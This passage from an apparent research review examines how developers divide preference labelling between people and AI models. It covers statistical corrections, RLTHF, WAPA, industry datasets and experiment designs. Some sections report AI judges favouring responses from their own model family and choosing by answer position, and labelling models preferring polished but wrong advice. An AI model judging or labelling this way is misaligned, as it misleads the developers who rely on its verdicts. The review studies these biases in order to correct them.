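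Frankel and colleagues collected no new human judgements for these tests. The first two used existing labels from the Skywork and UltraFeedback datasets as the "human" labels, so whether people produced them depends on how each dataset was made. The third used an automatic check of the final answer instead of a person's judgement. The tests show that the method can make good use of a small set of trusted labels, but they do not cover values that people dispute.

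### The factor-of-two limit

Correction saves the fewest human labels when the model is as good as the AI judge evaluating it, which is also when developers most want help. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited AI labels.

For example, suppose developers use an AI judge to check how often a new reward model picks the right response. The model and the judge are each right on 90% of pairs, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 18% of pairs, and the judge marks all of these as mistakes by the reward model, even though the reward model is right on half of them. On another 1% of pairs, both are wrong, so the judge misses the reward model's mistake.

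The judge's verdict is therefore correct 90% of the time, but its correlation with the truth is 0.62. Correction leaves 61% of the variance, so 100 human labels give about as precise an estimate as 164 would without it. If both were 99% accurate, 100 labels would be equivalent to about 196, approaching 200 as accuracy rises further.

Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations, the correction rarely did better than doubling the human labels, and only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. The discussion of testing covers further problems with using language models as judges in evaluation.

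### Tuning the correction on a few labels

The best weight, λ, depends on how closely human and AI labels match, and developers have to estimate this from the same small human sample. Mani and colleagues calculated what the extra estimate costs. For labels that follow a Gaussian distribution, the tuned correction beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the labels is greater than

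1/√(n − 2)

A safer procedure called cross-fitting estimates λ on one half of the sample and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves. It raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Human labels, n | Correlation needed | With cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Preference labels are not Gaussian, but Mani and colleagues suggest these figures as a rule of thumb. A developer with several hundred human labels will usually pass the threshold for an overall win rate. Falling below it becomes a practical problem when developers correct each kind of pair separately and have only about 20 human labels for a rare kind. If the AI labels on those pairs are no better than chance, tuning λ with cross-fitting increases the variance by 11%. Developers should then use only the human labels, which fits Young's proposal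 for distinctions that a model does not encode.

Without cross-fitting, the correction can also look more precise than it is. The usual formula always gives a narrower confidence interval than human labels alone, even when the true error is larger. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting gave wider intervals that contained the true value more often.

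### What each result assumes

Several of these results seem to conflict because they assume different conditions. At 90% agreement, the win-rate formula makes 100 human labels worth 278, which is more than the factor-of-two limit allows. That limit does not apply here, because the new assistant wins only half its comparisons while the AI labels are right 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues state that the correction never increases variance, but they assume that developers know the best weight. Mani and colleagues show that it can increase variance when developers have to estimate the weight. Frankel and colleagues avoid both limits by not requiring the estimate to be unbiased.

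| Result | What it measures | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4p(1 − p) | Variance of a corrected win rate | Balanced labels, unlimited AI labels, known best weight |
| Dorner and colleagues | Human labels saved when scoring a model | Unbiased correction, judge no more accurate than the model |
| Mani and colleagues | Variance of a corrected average | Weight estimated from the human sample |
| Xia and colleagues | Reward lost by the trained policy | Bounded rewards and weights |
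| Frankel and colleagues | Error of one training step | New random pairs at each step, some bias allowed |

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth, so they remove the difference between AI and human labels even when the human labels are wrong. For example, a correction based on Anthropic's early human labels would have moved AI labels back towards evasive answers, even where the constitution called for engagement. Developers who want a group's considered judgment need a sample that records it, and collecting one is more affordable when the sample is small. They could pay several members of the group to discuss each of 400 pairs, which would be impossible for 100,000.

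The basic versions also assume that the human sample represents all the pairs. If one kind of pair makes up 5% of the data, a random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of them, and a win rate on 20 pairs has a standard error of 11 points. Developers can instead have people label more of the rare pairs, as long as they adjust the weights. If 100 of the 400 pairs are rare, each rare pair should count 0.2 times in the overall correction and each common pair about 1.27 times. The 100 rare pairs also give a separate estimate of the AI's bias on that kind of pair, with a standard error of at most about 5 points if the AI agrees with people at least three-quarters of the time.

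## Ways to divide the labelling between people and models

A random sample of human labels can correct the average bias in AI labels, but it doesn't identify which pairs most need a person. Developers can divide the work by value, by individual pair or by training stage. They can also divide it by level, so that people write the rules and models apply them. Each choice depends on a different assumption about where AI labels go wrong.

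### Four units of division

Suppose a tenant asks whether they can stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the heating. One response says yes and includes a polished letter to send. The other warns that withholding rent can lead to eviction in some places and suggests checking the local rules first. The target judgement favours the warning, but the labelling model picks the letter because it looks more complete.

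| Unit | What people do | Assumption about AI errors | Who judges the tenant's pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Label all pairs about certain values | Errors cluster in values that developers can name in advance | Depends on which value the pair counts under |
| Pair | Label pairs that a signal picks out | Errors leave a trace, such as low confidence | A person, if the signal picks it out |
| Stage | Label pairs in an early stage | Later errors resemble early ones | A person, if it comes up early |
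| Level | Write principles or rubrics | Errors come from missing or unclear rules | A model, using rules that people wrote |

Dividing the labelling by value can be hard in practice, because one pair can involve several values. The tenant's pair involves both helpfulness and harm, since bad advice could lead to the tenant losing their home. *Constitutional AI* would send the pair to people if it were treated as a question of helpfulness, and to a model if it were treated as a question of harm. Young would probably leave it to a model, because he counts helpful versus unhelpful among the common distinctions.

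A division by level needs the least human labelling and lets a public group choose the principles. However, it works only if people can express their judgement as rules that the model can apply. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, compared ways of getting such rules from experts. Two experts had spent six months refining a codebook, a written set of labels and rules, for classifying what tutors say in online sessions. The researchers had six language models apply the first version of the codebook to 6,595 utterances the experts had never seen. They then asked experts about the cases on which the models disagreed most.

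In one condition, experts labelled these cases and explained their reasons, and a model turned the explanations into new rules. Models using the resulting codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that took six months. When experts instead answered a model's questions about unclear rules, agreement reached 60.5% at best. Revising the codebook without expert input lowered agreement. People may therefore convey a rule better by judging hard cases than by drafting it. Even with the best codebook, though, models got more than a third of the labels wrong, and classifying tutoring transcripts is a different task from choosing between two responses.

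### How RLTHF routes individual pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, divide the labelling pair by pair. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the aim is to spend human labels on the pairs that a model probably got wrong. The method works as follows:

1. A language model labels every pair, using a description of the task, the user's principles and a few worked examples.
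2. Developers train a reward model on these AI labels.
3. The reward model scores the same pairs. For each one, developers calculate d, the score of the response the AI chose minus the score of the other response, and rank the pairs by d.
4. Developers trust the labels with the highest d. They reverse the labels with the most negative d without asking anyone.
5. People label a batch of the remaining low-scoring pairs, starting from the cut-off for reversal.
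6. Developers train a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, then return to step 3.

The ranking is useful because a reward model learns the pattern that explains most of its training labels. If the AI chose the more accurate summary in most pairs but the less accurate one in a few, the reward model learns to score accurate summaries higher and gives those few labels a low or negative d. Xu and colleagues set the cut-offs from the shape of the ranked curve. If the trusted region starts where d is 2, for example, they reverse labels with d below −2.

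For the next round, developers repeat each human label several times so that the AI labels don't outweigh the human ones, and they leave out AI labels close to the doubtful region. After the last round, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

The researchers tested RLTHF on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 preference data, and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4o supplied the AI labels. They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset to concentrate the human effort, but the percentages of human labels below are shares of the full dataset. The win rates compare models trained with DPO against a fine-tuned baseline, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

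| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels used by RLTHF | 6% | 7% |
| *Accuracy on held-out preferences* | | |
| AI labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| RLTHF, trained on a quarter of the data | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| RLTHF, after relabelling all the data | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| *Win rate against the baseline* | | |
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI labels plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
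| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

When people labelled about 6% of the pairs, the gain in accuracy per human label was 15.9 times as large with targeted pairs as with random ones on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. GPT-4o mini, a weaker labelling model, started 2.6 and 5.6 points behind GPT-4o on the two datasets but had almost caught up once people had labelled 10% of the pairs.

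How developers combine human and AI labels matters as much as which pairs they send to people. In a separate five-round test on HH-RLHF, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.8% when the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI ones, and 75.7% with no human labels.

Xu and colleagues suggest that RLTHF beat training on all the human labels because it filtered out noisy ones. That is plausible, but an AI judge measured the win rates, and the "human" corrections came from labels already in the datasets. The accuracy figures are also surprisingly high. Reward models that Lee and colleagues trained entirely on human labels predicted held-out human choices only 72–79% of the time on similar tasks. The preferences used to test RLTHF were probably cleaner or easier to predict than ordinary human labels.

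### Signals that can trigger a human label

RLTHF sends a pair to a person when the reward model conflicts with the AI label. A signal that is easier to obtain is the labelling model's uncertainty, which is highest when it gives each response a probability of 50%. Developers can also have several models label each pair and send people the pairs on which the labels differ, as He and colleagues did with their tutoring data.

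Another approach considers who would benefit from the human label. Ding and colleagues call their version welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA). It first estimates the error in each AI label:

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Here p is the labelling model's probability that a particular person would prefer the first response, and μ is the average probability from three larger reference models. If p and μ are both 0.5, s is 0.25. If p is 0.95 but μ is 0.2, s is 0.72, so the pair goes near the front of the queue, whereas a rule based only on the labelling model's uncertainty would have skipped it.

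WAPA then multiplies s by its extra weights for prioritised and poorly represented people. After each selection, it updates its estimate of how well that person is represented, so one person doesn't keep receiving all the human labels.

The table shows how well each signal worked for choosing which 20% of comparisons in one of the four main datasets should receive true labels. Each figure is 100% minus the average squared error of the labels. In this test, the researchers gave everyone equal weight.

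| How the comparisons were chosen | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| Labelling model's uncertainty | 86.8% | 81.8% |
| Disagreement among reference models | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| WAPA | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| With knowledge of every AI error | 96.8% | 94.6% |

For the worst-represented people, selecting examples by the labelling model's uncertainty was no better than selecting them at random, and in the other three datasets it was at most 0.6 points better. A model often has low uncertainty even when it gets someone's preferences wrong. WAPA did best but closed only 57% of the gap between having no true labels and knowing where every error was.

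Part of its advantage came from the reference models, which were much larger than the 4-billion-parameter labelling model and could detect its mistakes. A developer who already labels with the best available model has no better one to compare it with. When a better model exists, developers may not need a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, for example, describes a system that sends uncertain cases to a more expensive model.

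Giving priority to one group takes labels away from others. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of people, that tenth received more than a third of the true labels. The quality of its labels rose by 9–10 points, but average quality fell, as did quality for the worst-represented people. A stronger preference for helping poorly represented people reduced these losses, though the favoured group did somewhat worse. Developers have to choose the weights, because measuring label quality can't determine whose preferences deserve priority.

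The 2026 experiments trained on synthetic preferences, but a small human evaluation gives some support to the results. Thirteen people ranked responses by how well they suited a described person. The model trained with WAPA had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.31 for the model trained on all the true labels and 2.75 for random selection (lower is better). However, the raters put the fully labelled model first more often, in 38% of rankings compared with 27% for the WAPA model.

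### Confident errors that models share

All these signals can miss the tenant's pair. Suppose the labelling model and every reference model give the polished letter a 95% chance of being better. WAPA estimates the error at 0.05, but the actual error is 0.90 because the target judgement favours the warning. WAPA would estimate 0.25 for a pair that every model puts at 50%, so people would see that pair first. The models all agree on the tenant's pair, so a rule based on disagreement would never select it.

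RLTHF could make the problem worse. If the AI favours polished answers throughout the dataset, the reward model learns this preference and gives the wrong label on the tenant's pair a high d, so the pair joins the trusted training data. If the AI labelled a similar pair correctly, that label would conflict with the learned pattern, and the method could reverse it automatically. Unusual but correct judgements are most at risk, which is a serious problem if developers want human labels mainly for rare distinctions.

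As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check some of the trusted labels, but this check covers less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, people would check fewer than 100. A kind of pair that made up 1% of the trusted labels would appear about once among those, and a single disagreement would look like noise.

Shared errors are too common to ignore. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and counting disagreements would not have flagged those items. Developers can look for such errors by having people label a random sample of pairs. This is inefficient because most of the sampled pairs would not contain shared errors, but it would reveal errors that targeted labelling would miss.

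### Splitting a budget between kinds of human judgement

Human judgements also differ in cost. A person can work out the right answer, or say which of two AI answers is closer to it. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to divide a fixed budget between these two options. For example, two models might rate the politeness of a message at 14 and 16 on a 25-point scale. Developers could pay a person a little to say which rating is closer, or pay more for a careful human rating, which would also show which AI rating was closer. The study treats the AI ratings as free.

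Let a comparison cost 1 and a careful rating cost c. Let e₃ be the share of the relevant variation that developers can predict from the AI ratings alone, e₂ the share when they also have a comparison, and e₁ the share with a careful rating. If people receive items at random, the best budget includes some comparisons when

c > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

The right-hand side is the information gained from a careful rating divided by the information gained from a comparison. Suppose the shares are 0.4 with AI ratings, 0.6 with a comparison and 1 with a careful rating. A careful rating then adds 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a comparison adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The ratio is 3, so comparisons are worth buying when a careful rating costs more than three times as much as a comparison.

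The saving can still be modest. If a careful rating costs 10, developers with a budget of 1,000 could buy 100 of them. With unlimited AI ratings, the best mixture is about 90 careful ratings and 100 comparisons, which reduces the variance of the estimate by about 8%.

Developers need some careful ratings, however cheap comparisons become. If the right politeness rating is 10, a person will say that 14 is closer than 16, but that choice doesn't show that both are too high. Dong and colleagues prove that when careful ratings contain information that comparisons lack, the variance grows without limit as the share of careful ratings approaches zero. The same problem arises in preference training if people only choose between the verdicts of two AI judges with the same bias.

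The full method also chooses which items people should judge. It gives every item a known probability of receiving each kind of judgement, then gives more weight to the judgements that were less likely to be collected. This prevents targeted selection from biasing the estimate, but only if every item has some chance of a careful rating. The researchers suggest a minimum probability of around one in a million to keep the calculation stable. Developers who wanted to find shared errors would need a much higher minimum.

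In tests on 5,512 online requests, the method estimated how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". It gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on careful ratings did. The intervals still contained the reference value about 90% of the time, as intended. The researchers derived the comparisons from existing human ratings and trained no reward model, so the benefit for preference training is untested.

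### What developers report

Skywork AI, which publishes open reward models, divides the labelling by stage. The company started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after checking them (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*).

People took part only in the first stage, which covered about 1 million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on human labels. They then searched for unverified pairs similar to those the model got wrong, up to eight for each mistake. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

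This search can find errors that uncertainty and disagreement miss. If a person had already labelled one tenancy question and the reward model got it wrong, the search would bring in similar questions, even if the models were confident about them. It only works if people have labelled at least one such pair.

The second stage involved no people. The researchers kept a pair's existing label if the reward model agreed with it, and language models relabelled many of the others. They also tried a filter based on a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. None of the labels entering this stage had originally come from people. If a label and the reward model both reflected the preference for polished answers, the label would pass the agreement check.

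In tests of a single round, AI labelling alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human labelling raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Putting similar human-labelled examples in the AI's prompt raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI labelling without them. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the starting model, so more data did not make up for poor labels.

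The size of the human contribution depended on what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and criteria | 72.1 |
| Also a strict protocol, search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Much of the apparent benefit of human labelling therefore came from instructions and tools. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels could be noise, since models trained on the three sets of pairs had already differed by up to 0.6 points. The benchmarks also cover many questions with checkable answers, so the results provide little evidence about disputed values. The main account of the method doesn't give the split between human and AI labels for the 1 million first-stage pairs.

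*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's public dataset of 40,476 samples, each judged by three to five people. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for samples in other languages. They could search the internet but not use language models, which kept their labels more independent of AI judgements than Skywork's.

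Conventional reward models, which return only a score, reached up to 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench when trained on this data. Both benchmarks test whether a model picks the better response. The best previously reported reward models scored 70.1% and 64.3%. The same starting model did worse on both tests when trained on older datasets, some of which included AI labels. But the datasets also differed in prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human labels.

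The results also show that human labels can carry a preference for longer responses, a common AI bias. A reward model trained on the English samples preferred a short correct response to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong response was longer. For the model trained on samples in other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Sending pairs to people will not fix a preference for length if the people share it or their instructions allow it.

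HelpSteer3-Preference also leaves out many of the pairs for which human judgement matters most. NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe content and samples on which annotators strongly disagreed, treating the disagreement as a sign of subjectivity or careless work. It also kept only the three most similar ratings for each sample. The high agreement in the finished dataset, a weighted kappa of 0.89, results partly from this filtering.

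Less is known about the leading commercial models. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, even though they had access to the strongest models. Wen and colleagues compared ICM with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. This suggests that these companies still valued human judgement in 2025. But specialists may write example answers or rubrics as well as label pairs, and their hiring doesn't show which pairs people judge or how the companies choose those pairs. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI labels is also unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these companies follows a division like Young's.

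## How to test a division of labelling work

Researchers outside the leading companies can test a proposed division of labelling work. The main difficulty is that changing who supplies the labels usually also changes the number of labels and their cost. A good experiment varies the source, number and cost of labels one at a time.

### Four arms on the same pairs

Suppose researchers have 10,000 preference pairs. A person labels each pair without seeing any AI label, and a model labels each pair under a written constitution. The researchers train one copy of a starting model on the human labels, another on the AI labels and another on both. A fourth copy gets no preference training. Each copy is one arm of a factorial experiment, which covers every combination of human and AI labels.

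The target judgement should come from people who supplied none of the training labels, since they would otherwise be grading a model trained on their own choices. A panel of people the assistant will serve could discuss each pair in a separate test set before judging it.

All arms of the experiment need to start from the same model, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from the pretrained model they are built on. Repeating the experiment with a second model family would show whether the result depends on the first. The trained arms should also be trained for the same number of updates, so a pair with only one label appears twice in training.

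The arm with both sources has twice as many labels as either single-source arm, so it could perform better just because it has more labels. Further arms match its number of labels and its cost. The table assumes that a human label costs $1 and an AI label $0.01.

| Arm | Human labels | AI labels | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Human | 10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| AI | 0 | 10,000 | $100 |
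| Both | 10,000 | 10,000 | $10,100 |
| *Same number as both* | | | |
| Two people per pair | 20,000 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Two models per pair | 0 | 20,000 | $200 |
| *Same cost as both* | | | |
| Human | 10,100 | 0 | $10,100 |
| AI | 0 | 1,010,000 | $10,100 |

Comparing equal numbers of human and AI labels shows whether a person or another model gives the more useful second opinion. To decide which labels to buy, a developer needs to compare sets that cost the same. Here, 10,000 human labels cost as much as about a million AI labels on new pairs, though the number of AI labels would be lower after including the cost of generating responses for those pairs.

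Researchers should train the arm that combines human and AI labels twice, once with equal weights and once with each source weighted by its measured reliability. Xia and colleagues warn that simply mixing a few human labels into many AI labels may reinforce the AI's bias. If only the weighted version outperforms training on either source alone, the combined labels contained extra information that equal weighting failed to use.

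### The interaction that counts against additivity

Let Q be an arm's score on the test pairs. The interaction is

I = Q(both) − Q(human) − Q(AI) + Q(neither)

It is zero when the gains from the two sources add up exactly, negative when they overlap and positive when each source makes the other more useful. The sign can depend on the scale. Suppose the arm with neither source guesses, and the reward models are equally confident on every pair and right as often as their confidence implies:

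| Scale | Neither | Human | AI | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% | 80% | 88% | −12 points |
| Information | 0 bits | 0.119 bits | 0.278 bits | 0.471 bits | +0.074 bits |

The same four models show overlap when measured by accuracy and the opposite when measured by information. Young's conjecture concerns information, so researchers should commit to measuring in bits before training. A test pair scores 1 + log₂ p, where p is the probability the reward model gave to the panel's choice. A model that gives the panel's choice 80% scores 0.68 bits, one that gives it 20% scores −1.32, and one that always gives it 50% scores zero. An overconfident model can score below zero even if it orders most pairs correctly, so before scoring, researchers should rescale each arm's rewards by one factor fitted on separate pairs.

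"Approximately additive" also needs a margin, and 10% of the information the weaker source provides alone is reasonable. In the earlier example, an 80% accurate AI label and a 70% accurate human label with independent errors together provided 0.042 bits less than the sum of what each provided alone. That shortfall is over a third of the human label's 0.119 bits, so it would count against additivity.

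For the trained models, the result counts against additivity if the whole 95% confidence interval for I lies outside the margin, and supports additivity if the whole interval lies inside it. A small experiment that finds no significant interaction usually does neither, because its interval is too wide.

Researchers can also measure the information in the labels without training a model. Both sources label the panel's test pairs, and the researchers count how often each combination of labels matches the panel's verdict. If the labels are additive but the trained models are not, the training method is losing information.

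Rare and common pairs need separate estimates of the interaction between human and AI feedback. As in the earlier rare-pairs example, the gains from the two sources may add together on rare pairs but overlap on common ones, in which case a single average would be wrong for both.

### Controls for what the human labels contribute

If the arm with both human and AI labels beats the arm with AI labels alone, any second opinion might have produced the same gain. To test this, another arm replaces the human labels with labels from a second AI model, so that two AI models label each pair. The second model should come from a different developer, because related models share more mistakes.

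Another control is to shuffle the human labels among the pairs, which keeps their number but removes their information. It is worth running because even labels that were right only half the time raised accuracy in one test by Frankel and colleagues.

A more revealing version of this test records whether each person chose the longer or shorter response, then shuffles those records across the comparisons. The longer response is still chosen as often as it was by people, but nothing else about the responses affects the new labels. If the new labels work as well as the real ones, people contributed little beyond a preference for length.

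Researchers should also vary the share of pairs that humans label, for example 1%, 5%, 20% and 100%. At each level below 100%, humans would label random pairs in one arm and rare pairs first in another. If Young is right and 5% of pairs are rare, human labels on those pairs should bring nearly all the benefit. If accuracy on common pairs keeps rising as people label more of them, common distinctions need human labels too.

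Researchers have to define the rare pairs before they see any results. Where a model's pretraining text is public, they could do this by counting how often each distinction appears in it. If they instead chose pairs on which the AI arm had done badly, human labels would seem to help there partly by chance. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, took a similar precaution in an experiment on AI judges. Before the analysis, they assigned 134 of their 200 prompts to exploration and the other 66 to confirmation, and timestamped the split.

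### How many test pairs the experiment needs

In the earlier rare-pairs example, sending 5% of pairs to people raised overall accuracy from 88% to 89.25% and accuracy on the rare pairs from 50% to 75%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, each arm needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

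Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Detecting the overall difference takes about 10,100 test pairs per arm, while detecting the difference on rare pairs takes about 55. If five panel members judged each test pair, that would mean 50,500 judgements for the overall difference and 275 for the difference on rare pairs.

Average accuracy can rise even when a new labelling method does much worse on rare pairs. Suppose the method raises accuracy on common pairs by 2 points and lowers it on rare pairs from 75% to 50%. If rare pairs make up 5% of the total, overall accuracy rises by 0.65 points, and a developer who looked only at the average would adopt the method.

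The formula assumes that the arms' results are independent, as they are when each arm has its own test pairs. Testing both arms on the same pairs usually takes fewer pairs, because only those that one arm gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the arms in the example differ only on rare pairs, and their errors on those pairs are independent, about 1,250 shared test pairs are enough for the overall comparison. If random variation in training makes them also differ on 5% of common pairs, about 3,600 are needed.

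Interactions are harder to detect than differences between two arms. Estimating an interaction combines four noisy scores instead of two, so detecting one takes about twice as many test pairs per arm as detecting a difference of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the difference, it takes about eight times as many.

Researchers need to train each arm several times, because adding test pairs does not reduce the variation between training runs. Skywork AI's reward models varied by up to 0.6 points, nearly half of the 1.25-point difference in the example.

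### An invented norm

Rare norms from real life are a poor test of whether a model encodes a distinction, because researchers can't be sure that the norms are absent from its training text. They can avoid this problem by inventing a norm. For example, the members of a fictional rowing club might consider it rude to thank someone before a job is finished. Each preference pair would contain two messages to a member who has agreed to repair a boat. The messages would differ only in whether they thank the member now or promise to do so after the repair.

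A model may favour early thanks because most people find it polite. To cancel out this preference, half the tests should use the opposite rule, under which the club considers delayed thanks rude. A labelling model that doesn't know the rule and always makes the same choice will then score exactly 50% across the two versions.

The experiment compares four conditions:

1. The model labels the pairs without learning the rule.
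2. The model labels them after reading one sentence that states the rule.
3. The researchers train the model on 10, 30, 100 or 300 labels from people who know the rule, and it then labels new pairs.
4. The model labels pairs about a familiar norm of the same form, such as greeting someone before asking a favour.

Young's account predicts chance accuracy in the first condition and high accuracy in the fourth. The other two show what kind of help the model needs. If one sentence brings accuracy close to 100%, the model lacked a fact that could be supplied without a large set of human labels. If the sentence doesn't raise accuracy that far but 300 labels do, the labels contained information that the prompt didn't.

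Success after only 10 labels would suggest that the model already represented the timing of thanks and only needed to learn that it mattered. A stricter test uses a fact that the model cannot infer from the responses. For example, the club could rank its founding families and expect messages to name the higher-ranked family first. The model cannot work out a new family's rank from labels about other families, so its accuracy on new families should stay at 50% however many labels it is trained on.

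About 30 pairs are enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from chance for one norm. The researchers should repeat the test with perhaps 20 unrelated norms, since a single norm might resemble something in the training text. They should also invent new norms for later models, whose training text may include the published ones.

In Wen and colleagues' poem test, ICM failed to find an unstated preference for the word "sun". The test is close to the first condition but used only one preference.

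### When the labelling model is also the better writer

AI labels can seem useful because the labelling model is stronger than the model that wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) call the model that writes the examples the teacher and the model that labels the pairs the critic. In many datasets of the time, the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the critic was the stronger GPT-4.

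Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of their prompts, then used GPT-4's labels on the other 90% for DPO. For nearly all the models, this clearly beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to every prompt, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points in win rate. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers, without any preference labels, matched or beat RLAIF for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

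In a simulation with 100 possible responses, the teacher's typical response ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from perfectly accurate labels on the student's responses, because the student rarely produced a very good response. Sharma and colleagues suggest that labels could help more if the labelled pairs included better responses.

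These results come from early 2024 and measure general instruction-following, so they may not apply to current models or to particular values. Sharma and colleagues also caution against extending them to human labels. People find it harder to write an excellent answer than to recognise one, so human preferences can improve on human examples.

The factorial experiment should therefore start every arm from a model fine-tuned on the labelling model's answers, and include an arm that trains on more of those answers instead of preference labels. If this arm does as well as the AI-label arm, developers can get the same gain from the labelling model's answers without using its preference labels.

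The starting model also affects the result. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on preference pairs built from their own responses and from each other's. Against a fixed opponent, Mistral won 71.1% of its comparisons after training on its own pairs and 68.5% after training on Llama's. Llama won 45.0% after training on its own pairs and 47.6% after training on Mistral's.

### AI judges in place of people

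Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model, with the same prompt, as both critic and final evaluator. This made their finding more striking, because RLAIF failed to beat imitation even when trained on the evaluator's own preferences. In a comparison of human and AI labels, however, the same choice would favour the AI labels. If the labelling model preferred polished answers to accurate ones, training would teach that preference and the evaluation would reward it.

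A similar problem can arise when the judge is a different model from the same family. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare responses from every pair of families. No judge assessed its own responses. On average, a family's responses received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three judges. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

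A judge's bias toward its own model family is better measured by comparing its verdicts with other judges' verdicts on the same responses. Comparing its support for its own family's responses with its support for other families' mixes bias with differences in quality. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's responses 62.0% of the time and the other families' 46.0%, a gap of 16 points. But Qwen's responses were also the strongest, and the other judges supported them 54.4% of the time, so the difference due to the judge is only 7.6 points. For Yi, the weakest family, comparing the Yi judge's support across families suggests no bias, while comparing the judges on Yi's responses again gives 7.6 points.

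The quality differences that Awuni and colleagues measured, including verdicts from two human annotators, did not explain the effect. Responses from a judge's own model family were easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect by 61%, though the researchers do not claim that familiarity causes the bias. The models tested were older open-weight ones, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

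Some of the self-preference reported in other research may not be real. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests for this bias by measuring how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. This objection applies less to the comparison by Awuni and colleagues because all four judges saw the same pairs.

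Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. In the medical evaluations in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), revealing the names reduced this self-preference by about 8%, and removing the scoring rubric did not reduce it. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family more favourably than outside judges did, although this comparison included judges' rankings of their own answers.

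A lift of 6.7 points is more than five times the 1.25-point difference in the rare-pairs example, so the main evaluators should be people from the target group who have not labelled the training data. AI judges from unrelated model families can cover more test pairs, with a sample of human judgements to correct them. Each AI judge should compare every pair in both orders, because Awuni and colleagues found that the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of cases. Random errors around a stable preference would change the winner at most half the time, so some judges must have been choosing by position.

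### Naming what each set of labels teaches

Win rates do not show which preferences a model learned from its labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, introduced a method for describing those preferences in words. It works in three steps:

1. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder reads the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
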